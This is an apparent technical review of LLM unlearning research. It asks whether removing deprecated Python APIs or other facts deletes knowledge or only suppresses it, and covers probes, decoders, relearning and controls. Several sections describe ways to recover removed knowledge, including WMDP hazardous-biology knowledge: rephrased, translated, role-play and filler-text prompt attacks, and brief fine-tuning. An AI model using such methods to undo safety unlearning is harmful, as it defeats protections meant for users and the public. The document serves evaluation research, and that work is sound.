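| Method | Forget quality, plain questions | Average recovery, % | Lowest prompt type, % | Highest prompt type, % |
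|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5 | – | – |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 | 47.5 | 87.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 | 50.0 | 85.0 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 | 70.0 | 95.0 |

By these figures, unlearning made the facts only slightly harder to recover. SimNPO looked almost perfect on plain questions, but about three quarters of the answers were still recoverable. Multiple choice had the lowest recovery rate for every method, so a benchmark that relies on it could underestimate how much can still be recovered from a model.

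The forget-quality scores are less impressive than they look because they come from a statistical comparison with a retrained model, which can easily miss a difference when there are only 40 questions. The scores also don't measure the share of questions that the model failed to answer. Gupta and colleagues don't report how often their judge would find a recovery when the unlearned model gets the original question, so it is unclear how much changing the prompts increased recovery.

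### How far to trust the recovery rates

One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand, without seeing the judge's scores, and agreed with the judge on seven. The researcher confirmed five of the seven recoveries the judge had found and identified one it had missed. The researchers describe the check as qualitative because they picked the ten responses to cover different methods and prompt types. Even with a random sample of ten, seven agreements would be compatible with a true agreement rate from about 35% to 93%.

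The judge's mistakes could make the recovery rates too high. When asked what one author's parents did for a living, a model answered that the father was an architect and the mother a journalist. The correct answer was a florist and a game developer. The judge scored the model's answer 0.739, far above the threshold for a recovery. Another model placed an author in the wrong genre and scored 0.213, which also counted as a recovery.

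Gupta and colleagues also compared the judge's scores with ROUGE-L, a measure of overlapping wording, and found a correlation of 0.924 over 1,280 responses. This correlation is weak evidence that the answers were correct, because the wrong answer about the parents has nearly the same sentence structure as the right one and would also score highly on ROUGE-L.

Some answers are also easy to guess. The paper's main example of a recovery is that the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A model never trained on him might well give the same answer. Such a model is an essential control here, but the paper reports no recovery rate for one.

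If u is the recovery rate of the unlearned model, o that of the original and c that of the control, the share of recoverable knowledge left is

(u − c) / (o − c).

For NPO, a control rate of 20% would give (72.8 − 20)/(87.5 − 20), or 78%, and a control rate of 60% would give 47%. Both control rates are invented, but they show that the same 72.8% could mean that unlearning removed about a fifth of the knowledge or about half of it.

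Plain questions in seven other languages produced far fewer recoveries, 33 in 1,116 responses (2.95%). The researchers scored these responses using ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 instead of the judge. If they used English reference answers, a correct reply in Arabic or Japanese would share almost no words with the reference and would count as forgotten. That would fit the recovery rates of 10% for German and zero for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Gupta and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly with the recovery rates for English prompts.

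### Forgetting too little and too much

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, test unlearning on real events instead of invented authors. Their benchmark, SUITE, has four topics with 25 facts each. One direct question is how many seconds after liftoff the space shuttle Challenger broke apart. The reverse question is which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and an indirect question identifies the disaster by its date instead of its name. Each question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if no variant elicits it.

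SUITE also measures whether the model forgets too much. The retain questions closest to the forgotten topic cover facts about the same shuttle that don't concern the accident, such as the year of its first flight. Others copy the sentence structure of a forget question or use the word "Challenger" in an unrelated sense.

The table shows results for the Challenger topic on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. "Narrow training" uses only direct questions about the facts to be forgotten and fewer kinds of retain questions. JensUn trains the model towards a refusal, and PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem.

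| Method | Facts still known after narrow training, direct questions, % | Same models, all question types, % | Facts still known after training on SUITE, all question types, % | Nearest retain questions right after narrow training, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 100 | 100 | 44 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| JensUn | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO | 16 | 96 | 12 | 16 |
| PDU | 12 | 92 | 36 | 12 |
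| RMU | 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

After unlearning with NPO or RMU, models appeared to have forgotten most of the facts until they were asked about them from another direction. Unlearning with gradient difference, which gave the best trade-off on deprecated APIs, held up much better, but it also removed all of the nearest facts that the model should have kept. The training data mattered at least as much as the loss function in this case. More varied data largely solved the problem for NPO, although it did nothing for RMU.

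RMU's failure shows that a learned trigger can be superficial. The model reacted to every capitalized "Challenger" but not to lowercase "challenger". A code model could similarly depend on the characters `torch.` before a call, so it is worth testing import aliases.

SUITE's scoring is deliberately strict. It tests each fact with three question types and 15 variants of each, and counts the fact as revealed if any of the 45 answers is correct. If the answers were independent, a model that answered correctly only 7% of the time would still reveal 96% of the facts. The variants are related, so this calculation is rough, but NPO's 96% clearly doesn't mean that the model answered 96% of the questions correctly.

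Peleg and colleagues then tried prompts in French and Spanish, role-play and other techniques for getting around a model's training. In models trained on SUITE, these prompts raised the share of facts still known by at most two percentage points. Gupta and colleagues found recovery rates above 70% with partly similar techniques. SUITE's ordinary questions had already revealed many of the facts the models still knew, which left fewer for the special prompts to reveal. But this can't explain the result for the best method, JensUn++, after which Llama revealed only 3% of the facts even with the special prompts. The varied training data probably helped, and the lenient judge in the TOFU study may explain another part of the gap.

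### Taking another route to the same fact

A model can also reach a fact through other facts it still knows. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026) build their tests from what a particular model knows before unlearning. Afterwards, they ask for the same knowledge through aliases and chains of several facts. According to the project page, *Beyond the Unlearning Mirage*, simple questions usually use dominant pathways in the model's activations, which unlearning disrupts, while questions that combine several facts can use other pathways, which often stay intact.

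*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) also finds that unlearned facts can leak through alternative chains of reasoning, sometimes more than through simple questions. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* maps the related facts a model retains and uses other language models to judge whether the unlearned fact follows from them. It checks these judges against human evaluations, so its results depend less on an untested judge than those of Gupta and colleagues.

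Peleg and colleagues object to the dynamic approach because Shah and colleagues use a knowledge graph built by a model to separate facts to forget from facts to keep, so some facts could be sorted into the wrong group. A model may then seem to leak a fact that nobody clearly asked it to forget, or seem to lose one it was meant to keep.

Similar routes exist in code. A model that no longer completes `torch.` with `svd` may still retain the information that older PyTorch versions had a singular value decomposition in the main package and that NumPy calls its version `svd`. Combining these facts gives the old name, `torch.svd`. This matters for a claim that the name was deleted, but a programmer who is completing a function is unlikely to lead the model through those steps.

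### Methods that withstood the changes

Not every study finds that changing the prompt brings the knowledge back. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity. They rewrote the questions as conversations and poems, translated them, removed technical terms and added irrelevant text. For most of the methods, none of these changes brought the knowledge back.

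The exception was ELM (erasure of language memory). Its accuracy rose from around 30% to 57.3% when irrelevant Hindi text was placed before the question. The original model scored 66.5%, and guessing gives 25%. The Hindi filler recovered most of what ELM seemed to have removed, but other rewordings had much less effect, so testing only a few could easily have missed this.

Four of the robust methods, including gradient difference, also damaged the model's general ability, which may explain part of their robustness. RMU and two other robust methods preserved most of that ability.

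RMU resisted rewording in Jang and colleagues' tests, but SUITE's questions recovered every fact. The answer format may explain some of this difference. The RMU model gave a properly formatted answer to only about 40% of the multiple-choice questions, and was right in about 40% of those, well above chance. Jang and colleagues scored the rest as guesses, which lowered the average. But they also found that the model's scores for the four options largely agreed with its written answers, so formatting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The studies also used different facts, models and versions of RMU.

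### What carries over to code

None of these prose studies tested API calls, and their success rates are weak evidence of how often a programmer will see torch.svd. Gupta and colleagues' prompts imitate a user who keeps revising a question until the model gives the answer, whereas a programmer gets a deprecated call by accident and usually doesn't want it.

The average deprecated-API rate over a realistic mix of prompts is the right measure for accidental use. SUITE's rule, under which a single success counts as a failure to forget, suits a deletion claim. These measures can give opposite impressions of the same model. Gradient difference left Qwen2.5-Coder with a deprecated-API rate of about 5% on held-out prompts. If that chance applied independently to each of 45 prompts for one API, the model would have about a 90% chance of writing the old call at least once.

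SUITE's reverse questions also need a different interpretation for deprecated APIs. A model that recognises torch.svd as out of date has failed to forget it by SUITE's standard, but a team migrating old code needs the model to recognise that.

Liu and colleagues' forget set contains only unfinished functions from modern code, much as the narrow training set in SUITE contained only direct questions. Adding old files, import aliases and natural-language requests to the forget set might make the effect hold more widely. The retain set would then need similar calls, such as torch.linalg.svd and numpy.linalg.svd, and projects pinned to old PyTorch versions in which torch.svd is correct. Without these, a model could learn to avoid svd everywhere, just as the models in SUITE forgot the shuttle along with the accident.

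Of the six changes, old code in the prompt deserves the most attention because it had a large effect on the original models in Wang and colleagues' study. The prose studies can't show how large this effect is after unlearning, because their prompts don't include examples of the behaviour the model is meant to avoid.

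## Whether the knowledge is deleted or only suppressed

A model's weights may still hold the name torch.svd even if the model never writes it in response to a developer's prompts. Researchers therefore also examine the model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, or fine-tune the model slightly to see whether the call returns. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, classes most gradient-based methods as suppressing behaviour rather than weakening the knowledge in the activations. In another survey, Ren and colleagues call the same family of methods "removal-intended" but add that irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee, so the two surveys disagree less than their labels suggest.

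### CodeUnlearn-Bench

Only one benchmark seems to have tested directly whether unlearning deletes a model's knowledge of deprecated APIs or only suppresses it. *Suppression is not Deletion*, a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), introduces this benchmark, CodeUnlearn-Bench, which has tests along six axes, from direct prompting to a separate probe for each layer of the model. Only the abstract appears to be public. It gives no accuracies or recovery rates and doesn't name the models, the libraries or the other axes.

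The researchers tested four unlearning recipes on code models with about 7 billion parameters. The models were quantized, meaning that they store each weight with fewer bits. The recipes were:

- supervised fine-tuning, which is ordinary training on chosen completions;
- gradient ascent with a retain term, the same idea as gradient difference;
- ReLearn, which trains a model on new answers that leave out the unwanted knowledge;
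- a Fisher-weighted task vector. A task vector is the change in the weights that comes from fine-tuning on some behaviour, and subtracting it weakens that behaviour. The Fisher weighting adjusts the change according to how much each weight matters.

At every checkpoint during unlearning, linear probes distinguished deprecated from current APIs about as well as they did in the original model. A small recovery fine-tune also brought the deprecated calls back in two model families and with two libraries. The researchers conclude that the unlearning recipes suppress the calls without erasing the underlying representation, and that testing by direct prompting alone overstates how much knowledge is gone.

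The recovery result is better evidence than the probe result because it concerns what the models write. The meaning of the probe result depends on exactly what the probe detects.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. A researcher could use one to test whether a model has knowledge of deprecated APIs.

1. Collect code examples and label each one 1 if it uses a deprecated API and 0 if it uses the replacement.
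2. Run each example through the model and record the activations of one layer at one token. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this is typically a vector h of about 4,000 numbers.
3. Train a weight vector w and a constant b so that p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))) is close to the label. The model's own weights stay fixed.
4. Measure the accuracy on new examples. With equal numbers of both labels, guessing gives 50%.
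5. Repeat this for every layer, and then for the unlearned model.

A linear probe's accuracy on its training examples is weak evidence that the model still has the knowledge. A probe on 4,096 activations can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 examples, including a random one, provided the examples are in general position.

Training a new probe on the unlearned model is a fairer test of deletion than reusing the original model's probe. If the old probe fails and a new one succeeds, the information is still there, but unlearning has moved it to a different direction in the activations.

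Suppose a probe's accuracy is 95% both before and after unlearning. The model's activations then separate the two groups of examples as well as they did before. But the groups also differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that the model still encodes which API is deprecated.

### Spelling and coding style

The most obvious difference is the spelling. If the researcher records the activations after the model has processed the call, the name is already in the input. The model first looks up a vector for each token, and the vector for `svd` differs from the one for `linalg`, so a probe could tell them apart even in an untrained model with random weights.

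A probe that distinguishes torch.svd from torch.linalg.svd by the model's activations will probably work as well after unlearning as before, whether the knowledge was deleted or only suppressed. Even a model with no knowledge of torch.svd has to process the name when a programmer pastes it in, so its activations will differ from those for torch.linalg.svd.

Recording the activations just before the call avoids the spelling problem but creates another. The label is now whichever API the programmer went on to write, and Wang and colleagues found that old code tends to use different variable and function names. A probe could therefore predict the label from those names, even in a model that retains nothing about torch.svd.

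A probe that performs "on par with the base model" is therefore weak evidence of suppression at either position. A large drop after unlearning would have been more informative, because ordinary differences in spelling and style wouldn't explain it.

### Information the model doesn't use

A probe can also detect real knowledge that the model doesn't use when it writes. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) compared the chat model Llama-2 with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. On easy questions, probes trained on labelled answers were about equally accurate in both models, and clearly more accurate than Llama-2's own answers. On hard questions, the probes were slightly less accurate in the unlearned model, but in both models they were still more accurate than the original Llama-2's answers.

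So the probes found correct answers to questions that even the original model often got wrong. They may have found knowledge that Llama-2 doesn't normally use, or they may have learned patterns from the labels that have little to do with the books. The study also tested probes trained without labels, which look for a direction along which a statement and its opposite get opposite scores. These were unstable from layer to layer in the unlearned model, possibly because they had found a contrast other than true versus false.

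Information can survive in a network without affecting its output. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies toy networks with a ReLU, a function that turns every negative number into zero. Suppose a feature scores 2 on one input and 1 on another, and unlearning lowers both scores by 3. The scores become −1 and −2, so the ReLU outputs zero for both. A probe placed before the ReLU can still tell the two inputs apart, and adding the 3 back restores the feature completely.

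In the study's experiments, restoring the old constant brought the feature back only partly, and could fail altogether if training had also been allowed to change the network's internal representation. Stronger probes still found traces of features that training had weakened, so a failed linear probe doesn't prove deletion either. The network was very small, and the study doesn't claim that language models behave the same way.

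To find out whether a code model uses what a probe detects, a researcher can remove the probe's direction from the activations while the model is running. If ŵ is w scaled to length 1, the new activations are

h′ = h − (ŵ·h) ŵ.

The original model then completes the same prompts with the probe's direction removed. If it writes torch.svd much less often, and removing a random direction has no such effect, the direction matters for the call. If the rate doesn't change, the model doesn't need that direction to write the call, at least for these prompts.

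### Controls for the probe result

Several easy-to-run controls would help show what the CodeUnlearn-Bench probes detect. *Hidden not Deleted* recommends including inputs that lack the target, so one control is to test the probes on code without the target API.

| Control | Procedure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Give the examples random labels | Accuracy on new examples stays above 50% |
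| Arbitrary labels for each API pair | Toss a coin to decide which API in a pair counts as deprecated, and use that choice for all its examples | Accuracy is as high as with the true labels |
| Invented API pairs | Train the probe on real pairs and test it on `torch.spectra` and `torch.linalg.spectra` | The probe consistently labels `torch.spectra` as deprecated |
| Code without either API | Test the probe on old and new files that contain neither name | The probe still separates old files from new ones |
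| Never-trained control | Train the same probe on a model that never saw the API | Accuracy is as high as in the unlearned model |

Shuffling the labels is the best-known of these controls and the least useful here. It reveals some experimental errors, such as testing the probe on its training examples. But it also breaks the link between label and spelling, so a probe that relies entirely on spelling would fall to 50% accuracy and appear to pass.

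Invented pairs test more directly whether a probe relies on spelling. A probe can correctly classify every function that moved from `torch` to `torch.linalg` by treating `linalg` as a sign of current code, but it would also label the invented `torch.spectra` as deprecated.

The never-trained control helps most in telling deletion from suppression. Let o, u and c be the probe's accuracy in the original model, the unlearned model and the control. The share of detectable knowledge that survives unlearning is (u − c)/(o − c), the same formula as for recovery rates. Suppose o is 98% and u is 97%. If c is 60%, the share is 37/38, so almost all the detectable knowledge has survived. If c is 96%, the formula gives one half, but it divides one percentage point by two, so ordinary sampling error could change the answer completely. A probe that does this well in the control can't measure unlearning.

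Training such a control from scratch takes a lot of compute. It takes less to invent a small library with a deprecated function and fine-tune one copy of a model on code that uses it. A second copy gets the same training without that function and becomes the control. Other unlearning studies have used this approach, but Liu and colleagues point out that the extra training changes the model's existing knowledge. Newly learned code may also be easier to unlearn, as in PROD's insecure-code task.

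*UNBIND* (2026) shows how much a comparison model can change how a result is interpreted. Its method steers a code model's activations while it runs, to stop it reproducing particular files. On code from The Stack, a large public collection, a Qwen model's output had a BLEU overlap of 0.1531 with the code to be forgotten. UNBIND reduced the overlap to 0.0042, well below the 0.0872 scored by a model retrained without that code.

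That is far below the level of the retrained model, which is supposed to be the ideal. The retrained model scores 59.99 on the study's combined measure of forgetting and usefulness, while UNBIND scores more than 98. Programmers write similar things, so code overlaps with other code even when nobody has memorised it, and a model that avoids even this overlap is suppressing it. However, the retrained model is an imperfect stand-in for one that never saw the code, because its base model could have seen it in pretraining.

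### Training a decoder instead of a classifier

A harder test requires the probe to produce the forgotten answer. *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, a 2026 paper on leakage from hidden states that shares its title with the earlier study of related facts, applies this test to prose. For each layer, it trains a small decoder, initialized from the unlearned model's output layer, to turn the activations into text. It trains each decoder on part of the forget set and scores it on the rest.

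On three benchmarks (TOFU, MUSE and WMDP), the decoders recovered much of the information that the models no longer produced. The paper concludes that current methods mainly make the output layer insensitive to knowledge that is still in the activations. Recovering an answer is stronger evidence than telling two names apart, because the decoder has to supply information that the question doesn't contain.

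For code, a researcher could record the activations just before a call and train a decoder to predict the next tokens from them. But the decoder could learn from its own training examples that `svd` often follows `torch.`, so the researcher would have to hold out whole APIs and run the same test on a never-trained control.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Another approach is to let the model relearn. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares models before unlearning, after unlearning and after a brief fine-tune. It uses the general-purpose models Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with arXiv abstracts and GitHub code as a "simple task" and mathematics problems as a "complex" one. According to Liu and colleagues, the GitHub code came from Yi-6B's pretraining data, so the test concerns knowledge the model acquired in ordinary training.

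Xu and colleagues call forgetting catastrophic if the model also loses what it should have kept, and reversible if relearning almost restores the original performance on the forget set. This gives four outcomes:

| | Relearning restores the forget set | Relearning doesn't restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Other abilities remain | Reversible, non-catastrophic | Irreversible, non-catastrophic (the ideal) |
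| Other abilities collapse | Reversible, catastrophic | Irreversible, catastrophic |

A single unlearning request on Yi-6B usually caused reversible, non-catastrophic forgetting. With gradient ascent and a KL constraint, for example, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on the learning rate. One round of fine-tuning on the forget set brought it back to about 77%. Unlearning had also lowered accuracy on the retain set by 7 to 13 points, more than the 2–5% that Xu and colleagues give as typical for single requests.

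These figures combine code with arXiv abstracts, so they don't show whether code is easier to recover than prose. They also concern whole passages of code rather than API calls.

The researchers then sent up to 100 requests one after another. At moderate settings, gradient ascent and random labels made both forget-set and retain-set performance collapse, but relearning restored it. At high learning rates and with many requests, the damage was permanent. Most of the irreversible forgetting therefore occurred in models that had also lost much of their general ability. Xu and colleagues found only one case of what they call "seemingly" irreversible forgetting without such damage.

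Prompt attacks, jailbreaks, five forget-set examples in the prompt, and quantization all failed to restore the knowledge in models that had collapsed but could still recover through relearning. A model can therefore pass all of these tests and still return to its old behaviour after a short fine-tune.

But recovery after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model still had the knowledge. Xu and colleagues limit the fine-tuning data to the size of the forget set, and recovery was fastest when they used the forget set itself. A model that had never seen that code would also improve after training on it. In several runs with repeated requests, the relearned model did better on the forget set than the original, which regaining old knowledge alone can't explain.

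Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning can act as a kind of regularisation that helps the model learn afterwards. A simpler possibility is that the model learned more about those examples from fine-tuning than from pretraining. Giving the same fine-tuning to a control model that was never trained on the examples would show how much of the recovery is new learning. The recovery result in CodeUnlearn-Bench needs the same control.

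### Measuring how far the activations move

Xu and colleagues also look for internal signs that forgetting will be permanent. They run the same inputs through different versions of a model and compare the versions layer by layer with four measures.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a layer's activations vary the most. PCA similarity is the cosine of the angle between that direction in the original model and in the unlearned one. It is 1 if the direction hasn't changed and 0 if the two directions are at right angles. PCA shift is the change in the average position of the activations along the original direction. If every activation moves by the same amount, the similarity stays at 1 and only the shift changes.

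Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares all directions at once. Let X and Y be tables of activations from the two models, with one row for each input and every column centred on zero. The linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. A value of 1 means that the inputs have the same arrangement relative to one another, even if unlearning has rotated or rescaled the whole space.

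Fisher information measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. For weight θᵢ, it is the average of (∂ log P(y | x)/∂θᵢ)² over a set of examples. If the values fall across many layers, unlearning has made the predictions less sensitive to the weights in those layers.

In Yi-6B on the combined text and code task, gentle gradient ascent left CKA near 1, and relearning restored it fully. With high learning rates or many requests, CKA dropped sharply in the deeper layers and didn't fully recover. The mean PCA distance, a summary measure, shows the same pattern. In one run at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the distance from the original model on the forget set was 133.20 after unlearning and still 104.58 after relearning.

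Their explanation is that changes confined to a few layers are easy to undo, while changes in many layers compound. In a simplified linear network, if each of L layers changes by a fraction ε, the output can change by up to (1 + ε)ᴸ − 1. A 5% change in one layer alters the output by at most 5%, but a 5% change in each of 32 layers could alter it by up to 376%. A small change close to the output can also greatly lower a token's probability while leaving the earlier layers almost intact.

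### Two readings of MUDAPIBench's layer analysis

Liu and colleagues applied the same four measures to their three code models after unlearning deprecated Python APIs. PCA similarity and CKA stayed close to 1 in every model after unlearning with gradient difference, DPO or NPO, and the PCA shift was small. Random-label fine-tuning changed the activations most, followed by SimNPO, while PROD and the KL constraint generally had limited effects. The activations changed mostly in the higher layers, nearest the output, but Fisher information also changed in the lower layers.

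Liu and colleagues see the limited internal changes made by gradient difference as a strength. The method still removed most of the deprecated calls, and the limited changes would explain why the models kept their other abilities. They recommend that future methods aim to change models only as much as needed to remove the target knowledge.

The same results are less reassuring when compared with those of Xu and colleagues, who found that relearning could undo forgetting in models whose activations had stayed close to the original. Gradient difference may have changed the model just enough to stop it from writing torch.svd, without removing the knowledge. The changes were concentrated near the output, which fits this explanation but also fits a model that settles on the exact API name only in its last layers.

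CKA and PCA similarity are probably too coarse to distinguish deletion from suppression. Suppose a layer's activations consist of 100 independent features of equal strength, and unlearning completely deletes one of them. CKA is then √(99/100), or about 0.995, so even complete deletion of a single API could look like no change. PCA similarity is no better, because it compares only the strongest direction, which is unlikely to be the one for torch.svd.

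The measures don't closely match the models' behaviour either. On Qwen2.5-Coder, gradient difference left far fewer deprecated calls than NPO, yet both kept the activations close to the original model's. Random labels changed the activations a great deal because they broke the model, so the change isn't evidence that the API knowledge in particular is gone.

Liu and colleagues report no relearning test. Fine-tuning the gradient-difference models on a few deprecated calls, alongside a control model never trained on such calls, would test more directly whether the knowledge was deleted or only suppressed.

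## Whether fine-tuning or compression brings the calls back

A team that downloads an unlearned code model will often fine-tune it on its own repositories, then store the weights in fewer bits so it fits on a cheaper graphics card. Either step could bring back torch.svd, even though the team isn't trying to recover it. *Suppression is not Deletion* provides the direct evidence on code models, where a recovery fine-tune brought deprecated calls back. The other experiments mostly test general-purpose models on facts stated in prose, so their recovery rates don't apply to Python APIs.

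### Why a few training steps can be enough

As an invented example, suppose unlearning has lowered the probability of `svd` after `torch.` from 0.50 to 0.05, leaving `linalg` at 0.75, `matmul` at 0.15 and everything else at 0.05. A step of ordinary training on a file that calls `torch.svd` raises the logit of `svd` by the step size times 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so the increase is larger when unlearning has made the token less likely. With a step size of 1, the first step raises the logit by 0.95 and the probability to 0.20, and the second step raises the probability to 0.45.

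The same arithmetic applies to any model that gives `svd` a probability of 0.05, including one that never saw `torch.svd`. But if unlearning mainly changed the output layers, the unlearned model's earlier layers may still recognise old PyTorch code that needs a singular value decomposition, and a few fine-tuning steps can reconnect them to the right token. A model that never saw the call would first have to learn when to use it.

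Fine-tuning on some forgotten items can also bring back others. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, suggest that unlearning adds a single shared mechanism that blocks everything in the forget set, so fine-tuning on part of the set disables the mechanism and brings back the rest.

Fine-tuning on data unrelated to the forget set can still undo unlearning if the unlearning depends on precise weight values. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, NPO leaves a model at a sharp minimum of the forget loss, where small changes to the weights are enough to reverse the unlearning.

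Three kinds of fine-tuning data therefore need separate tests:

| Fine-tuning data | Example | What it means if torch.svd returns |
|---|---|---|
| The forgotten calls | A company repository that uses torch.svd | The model recovered old knowledge or learned the call afresh |
| Related code | An old repository that uses torch.lstsq but not torch.svd | Probably old knowledge, unless the other calls give the name away |
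| Unrelated data | School mathematics problems | Almost certainly old knowledge |

### Fine-tuning on part of the forget set

Fine-tuning can undo unlearning with very little data when the data comes from the forget set. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) uses NPO to remove the biological knowledge covered by WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, from the chat model Zephyr-7B-beta. After one epoch of fine-tuning on as few as 20 to 60 forget samples, the model again gave harmful answers much like those of the original model. But this doesn't show how much the model had retained and how much it learned from the samples.

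In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger designed a test to distinguish removing information from hiding it. They split the facts into two sets, T and V, such that nobody could guess the facts in V from those in T. They made the model unlearn both sets, fine-tuned it on T and tested it on V. An equivalent test for code could make the model unlearn torch.svd and torch.lstsq, fine-tune it on old code that uses torch.lstsq but not torch.svd, and count how often the model writes calls to torch.svd.

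For facts the model had learned in pretraining, this fine-tuning recovered at least 88% of the accuracy on V. The paper's recovery rate is

accuracy of the unlearned model on V after fine-tuning / accuracy of the original model on V after the same fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning both models in the same way is a good control, but the ratio doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model gets 60% of four-option questions right and the unlearned model gets 53%, the ratio is 88%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores lowers it to 28/35, or 80%. Without that correction, a model that had forgotten everything would still have a ratio of 25/60, or 42%.

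Deeb and Roger also made unlearning more aggressive, until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%. Accuracy on V was still high after fine-tuning, so the need to preserve other abilities doesn't explain why unlearning failed to remove the facts.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found that an unlearned model could recover a name missing from the data it was later fine-tuned on. They trained Llama-2-7B on Harry Potter material, made it unlearn the books, and then fine-tuned it on passages that never mention Hermione Granger. When they asked which character fights for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily", but the fine-tuned model gave Hermione's full name.

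They ran a similar test on the 1.3-billion-parameter Phi-1.5, using TOFU's invented authors and hiding one book title per author. In both tests, the missing words came back in more than 70% of cases after light unlearning, but less often after longer unlearning. On TOFU, recovery declined after about 40 steps of fine-tuning, so a single test with a fixed number of steps could miss the peak.

### Related text and school mathematics

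Hu and colleagues also used public text only loosely related to the forgotten material. They picked 15 WMDP questions, found online articles on the same subjects and had a GPT model turn the articles into paragraphs of general knowledge that did not directly answer any test question. They fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B-beta on these paragraphs and had a GPT-4 judge score the answers to 70 questions.

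| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |

The original model scored 5.92, so all three models recovered most of the loss. The judge scored answers for relevance, which isn't quite the same as correctness. Some of the gain could also come from fluency. In the paper's example, the unlearned model responds with a broken string of words, and almost any ordinary text might help repair that.

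Fine-tuning on just a handful of examples can undo unlearning. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which RMU lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on five samples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%.

In a small 2026 experiment, an independent researcher fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model had answered 73.2% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. RMU lowered this to 28.1%, and fine-tuning raised it back to 69.5%. The NPO version rose from 26.8% to 49.3%. The version trained to say it doesn't know the answer had the smallest rise, from 35.2% to 40.4%.

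Scores rose for all six versions, but the rise for gradient difference is harder to interpret than the others. Its score went from 26.4% to 54.1%, while its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 24.9% to 54.7%. Gradient difference had left the model guessing on almost everything, so training on mathematics may only have restored its ability to answer questions. Higher scores also don't always mean better answers, since the NPO version wrote incoherent text even though its multiple-choice accuracy had risen.

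Fine-tuning on school mathematics can't teach a model virology, so the large recovery after RMU is strong evidence that much of the knowledge was still in the weights. This is weaker evidence about deprecated APIs, because the three groups that unlearned them didn't use RMU. A useful first test for code would be to take a model unlearned with gradient difference, fine-tune it on JavaScript, and then measure its deprecated-API rate in Python.

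### Recovering old knowledge or learning it afresh

Feng and colleagues object that fine-tuning can supply the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. The model predates TOFU, so it couldn't have known any of the authors. Its accuracy still improved significantly on the remaining questions, which concerned different people. The questions must share patterns that help a model choose the right option.

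They also found that the test format can change the result. After fine-tuning, unlearned models regained their accuracy on WMDP when the tester compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but they recovered less when the tester compared the probabilities of the full answers, especially if the unlearning method was NPO.

Optimised prompts can carry information too. In earlier work that Feng and colleagues examined, a 100-token string restored about 55% accuracy on fewer than 1,300 biology questions. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, a string of that length can hold about 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits, and encoding the correct answers would take about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. This shows only that the string has room for the answers. To show that a prompt can carry them, Feng and colleagues optimised one on a model they had deliberately overfitted to the test questions.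 That prompt raised the accuracy of the ordinary Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from 39.9% to 53.8%.

The objection doesn't overturn Deeb and Roger's main result, because learning a test format is unlikely to produce 88% recovery on facts that are independent of the training data. But it shows why a never-trained control needs the same fine-tuning as the unlearned model. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images as well as text, keeps the fine-tuning data separate from the test data and gives a model trained only on the retain set the same amount of fine-tuning as the unlearned model.

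For deprecated APIs, the developer would hold out whole APIs, not just some of their prompts. Suppose that after fine-tuning on other old calls, the deprecated-API rate for the held-out APIs is 30% in the unlearned model, 35% in the original and 10% in the control. The share of recoverable knowledge left is (30 − 10)/(35 − 10), or 80%. These rates are invented, but the control could plausibly reach 10% because a model fine-tuned on code that calls `torch.lstsq` and `torch.symeig` learns that old linear-algebra functions sit directly under `torch`, and can then easily guess `torch.svd`.

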